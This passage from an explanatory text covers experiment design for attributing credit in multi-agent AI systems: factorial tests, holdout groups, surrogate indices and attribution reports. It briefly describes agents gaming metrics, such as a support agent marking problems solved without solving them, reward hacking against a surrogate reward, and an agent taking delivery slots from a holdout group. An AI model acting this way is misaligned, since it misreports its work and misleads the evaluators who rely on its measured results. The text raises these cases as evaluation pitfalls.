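√(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.32

The alternative, known as a factorial test, is to toss a separate coin for every action in every run. Each action is then present in about 200 runs and absent from about 200, and the standard error of each effect is

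√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10

Every run now provides information about all ten actions. The one-at-a-time plan would need 4,000 runs to reach the same precision.

The random changes in the other nine actions also add noise. If each shifts the score by 0.5, a simple comparison has a standard error of 0.125. Estimating all ten effects in one regression removes almost all of this noise.

Interactions make the results of a factorial test harder to interpret. Take again the two programs that can each fix a bug alone. If both are switched on and off at random, adding the first raises the success rate by 1 when the second is off and by 0 when it is on, so its average effect is 1/2. But in a live system where the second program always runs, removing the first would change nothing. The factorial test gives the Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but includes each of the other programs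 by coin toss. It therefore averages over combinations that the live system may never use.

Keeping the tests close to normal operation reduces this problem. With fair coins, the other nine actions are all present in only 0.2% of runs. If the evaluator instead removes each action in 10% of runs, the other nine are all present in 39%. The estimates are less precise, however, because each comparison is now between about 40 runs and 360, which gives a standard error of 0.17.

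The evaluator can also measure an interaction by comparing one action's effect when another action is present with its effect when that other action is absent. With fair coins, each of the four combinations occurs in about 100 runs, so the standard error is 0.20, twice that for a single action's effect. Measuring an interaction equally well therefore takes four times as many runs. Ten actions form 45 pairs, and testing all of them at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if no interactions existed.

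In agent systems, one action is often possible only because another happened. For example, an evaluator can't randomize how a search result is used if the search never ran. It is easier to randomize settings the evaluator chooses before the run starts, such as which tools, subagents or instructions are available. The measured effect then includes everything that later agents do differently as a result. This kind of experiment shows whether having a subagent helps in general, but not whether starting it at a particular moment was right.

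### When results arrive a month later

A live system cannot be restored and rerun on the same customers. Suppose it makes 50 decisions a day and each result takes 30 days to arrive. By then it has made 1,500 more decisions. If the company looks only at its total sales, a change could come from any of these decisions or from something else, such as the weather. Estimating 1,500 separate effects from daily sales totals would take at least 1,500 days of data, which is more than four years.

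Random assignment solves much of this if the company can follow individual customers. For each type of decision, the system chooses between two options at random and records the choice. Thirty days later, the evaluator compares the customers who got each option. The delay doesn't bias the comparison, because later decisions affect both groups alike unless they respond to the first choice. If they do respond to it, their effects are part of its consequences. The evaluator learns the effect of a rule, such as offering a discount after a complaint, not the effect of a single decision on one customer.

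Many such tests can run on the same customers. In *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (2010), Tang, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Google did this for its search engine. Engineers sort the settings into layers, and each layer assigns visitors to its experiments independently of the others. A visitor can be in one experiment from every layer at once, as in the factorial test. Engineers put settings that could clash in the same layer, so that two experiments can't combine to show a visitor blue text on a blue background.

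A holdout group measures the combined effect of many changes. The company might keep 5% of customers on the old system for several months while everyone else gets each new change. With 100,000 customers and an outcome whose standard deviation is 1, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.015. This comparison can't show which change helped, but it helps check the results of the separate tests.

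That check matters because selecting the winners of many tests overstates their value. Suppose a company tests 100 useless changes and adopts those whose measured gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors. It will adopt two or three by luck, with an average apparent gain of 2.3 standard errors. The holdout comparison should show no real gain from them.

All these comparisons assume that treating one customer doesn't affect another. If an agent gives its customers earlier delivery slots by taking them from the holdout group, the difference between the groups will look like a gain even though the total number of early deliveries is unchanged. Assigning whole cities instead of individual customers reduces this problem, but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

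### Predicting the late outcome from early measures

Waiting 30 days for every test slows improvement, and some outcomes take years. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome. The method has three steps:

1. In older data that include both, learn to predict the late outcome from the early measures.
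2. Run the new experiment only until the early measures are available, and compute the prediction for every participant.
3. Compare the average prediction between the two groups.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new support agent keeps customers subscribed. In past data, 90% of customers whose problem was marked as solved on the first day stayed for 30 days, compared with 70% of the rest. The new agent raises the share marked as solved on the first day from 60% to 80%. Predicted retention therefore rises from 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. After one day, the company can estimate that the new agent raises 30-day retention by 4 percentage points.

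The estimate assumes that the new treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures, and that the early measures relate to the late outcome in the same way in the older data as in the experiment. If the agent marks problems as solved without solving them, the extra "solved" customers leave as often as before, and the true effect is zero, not the estimated 4 points. Adding more customers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

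Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California that followed people for nine years. The index used employment rates from the first year and a half to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one programme, and the early measures and the late outcome were both measures of employment.

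A larger test suggests that the method misses some beneficial changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results measured after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that had a clear benefit after 63 days. High overall agreement is easier to reach when many tests show no effect either way.

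Using the index as a training reward is riskier than using it to judge a finished change, because reward hacking can make the key assumption false. The company should therefore follow some experiments to the end and compare the final results with the predictions, especially after the agent has changed.

### What an attribution report should state

"The research agent caused the failure" is not yet a testable claim, because it doesn't say what the agent should have done instead. Zhang proposes a short card to accompany any claim about credit, with fields for the action, the alternative, the restored state, the way the attempt continued, and the uncertainty. Pakhomov and Nijkamp would add a measured check that an unedited replay behaves like the original. A report on one message might read:

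"We replaced the research agent's report at step 12 with a note that the search had found nothing. We restored the files and database to their state just before that step and let all agents respond to the change. The team succeeded in 62 of 100 reruns with the original report and in 41 of 100 with the note. The report raised the success rate by 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 35."

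A report's measured effect depends on which alternative the evaluator compares it with. The original might have made no difference compared with another typical report from the same agent, but might have lowered the success rate compared with a better one. The effect depends just as much on what the evaluator held fixed. As in the door example, making the later agents repeat their original messages would leave out anything they did in response to the report.

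The number of reruns lets people judge whether the evidence could have revealed an effect large enough to matter. With only five reruns of each version, the same success rates would give an interval of about 60 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If the evaluator tested 40 messages and reported only the one with the largest effect, the report should say so, and the evaluator should check the result with new reruns. If nobody reran anything, the report should say that its conclusion is a judgement from the log and give the log reader's known accuracy on similar failures.
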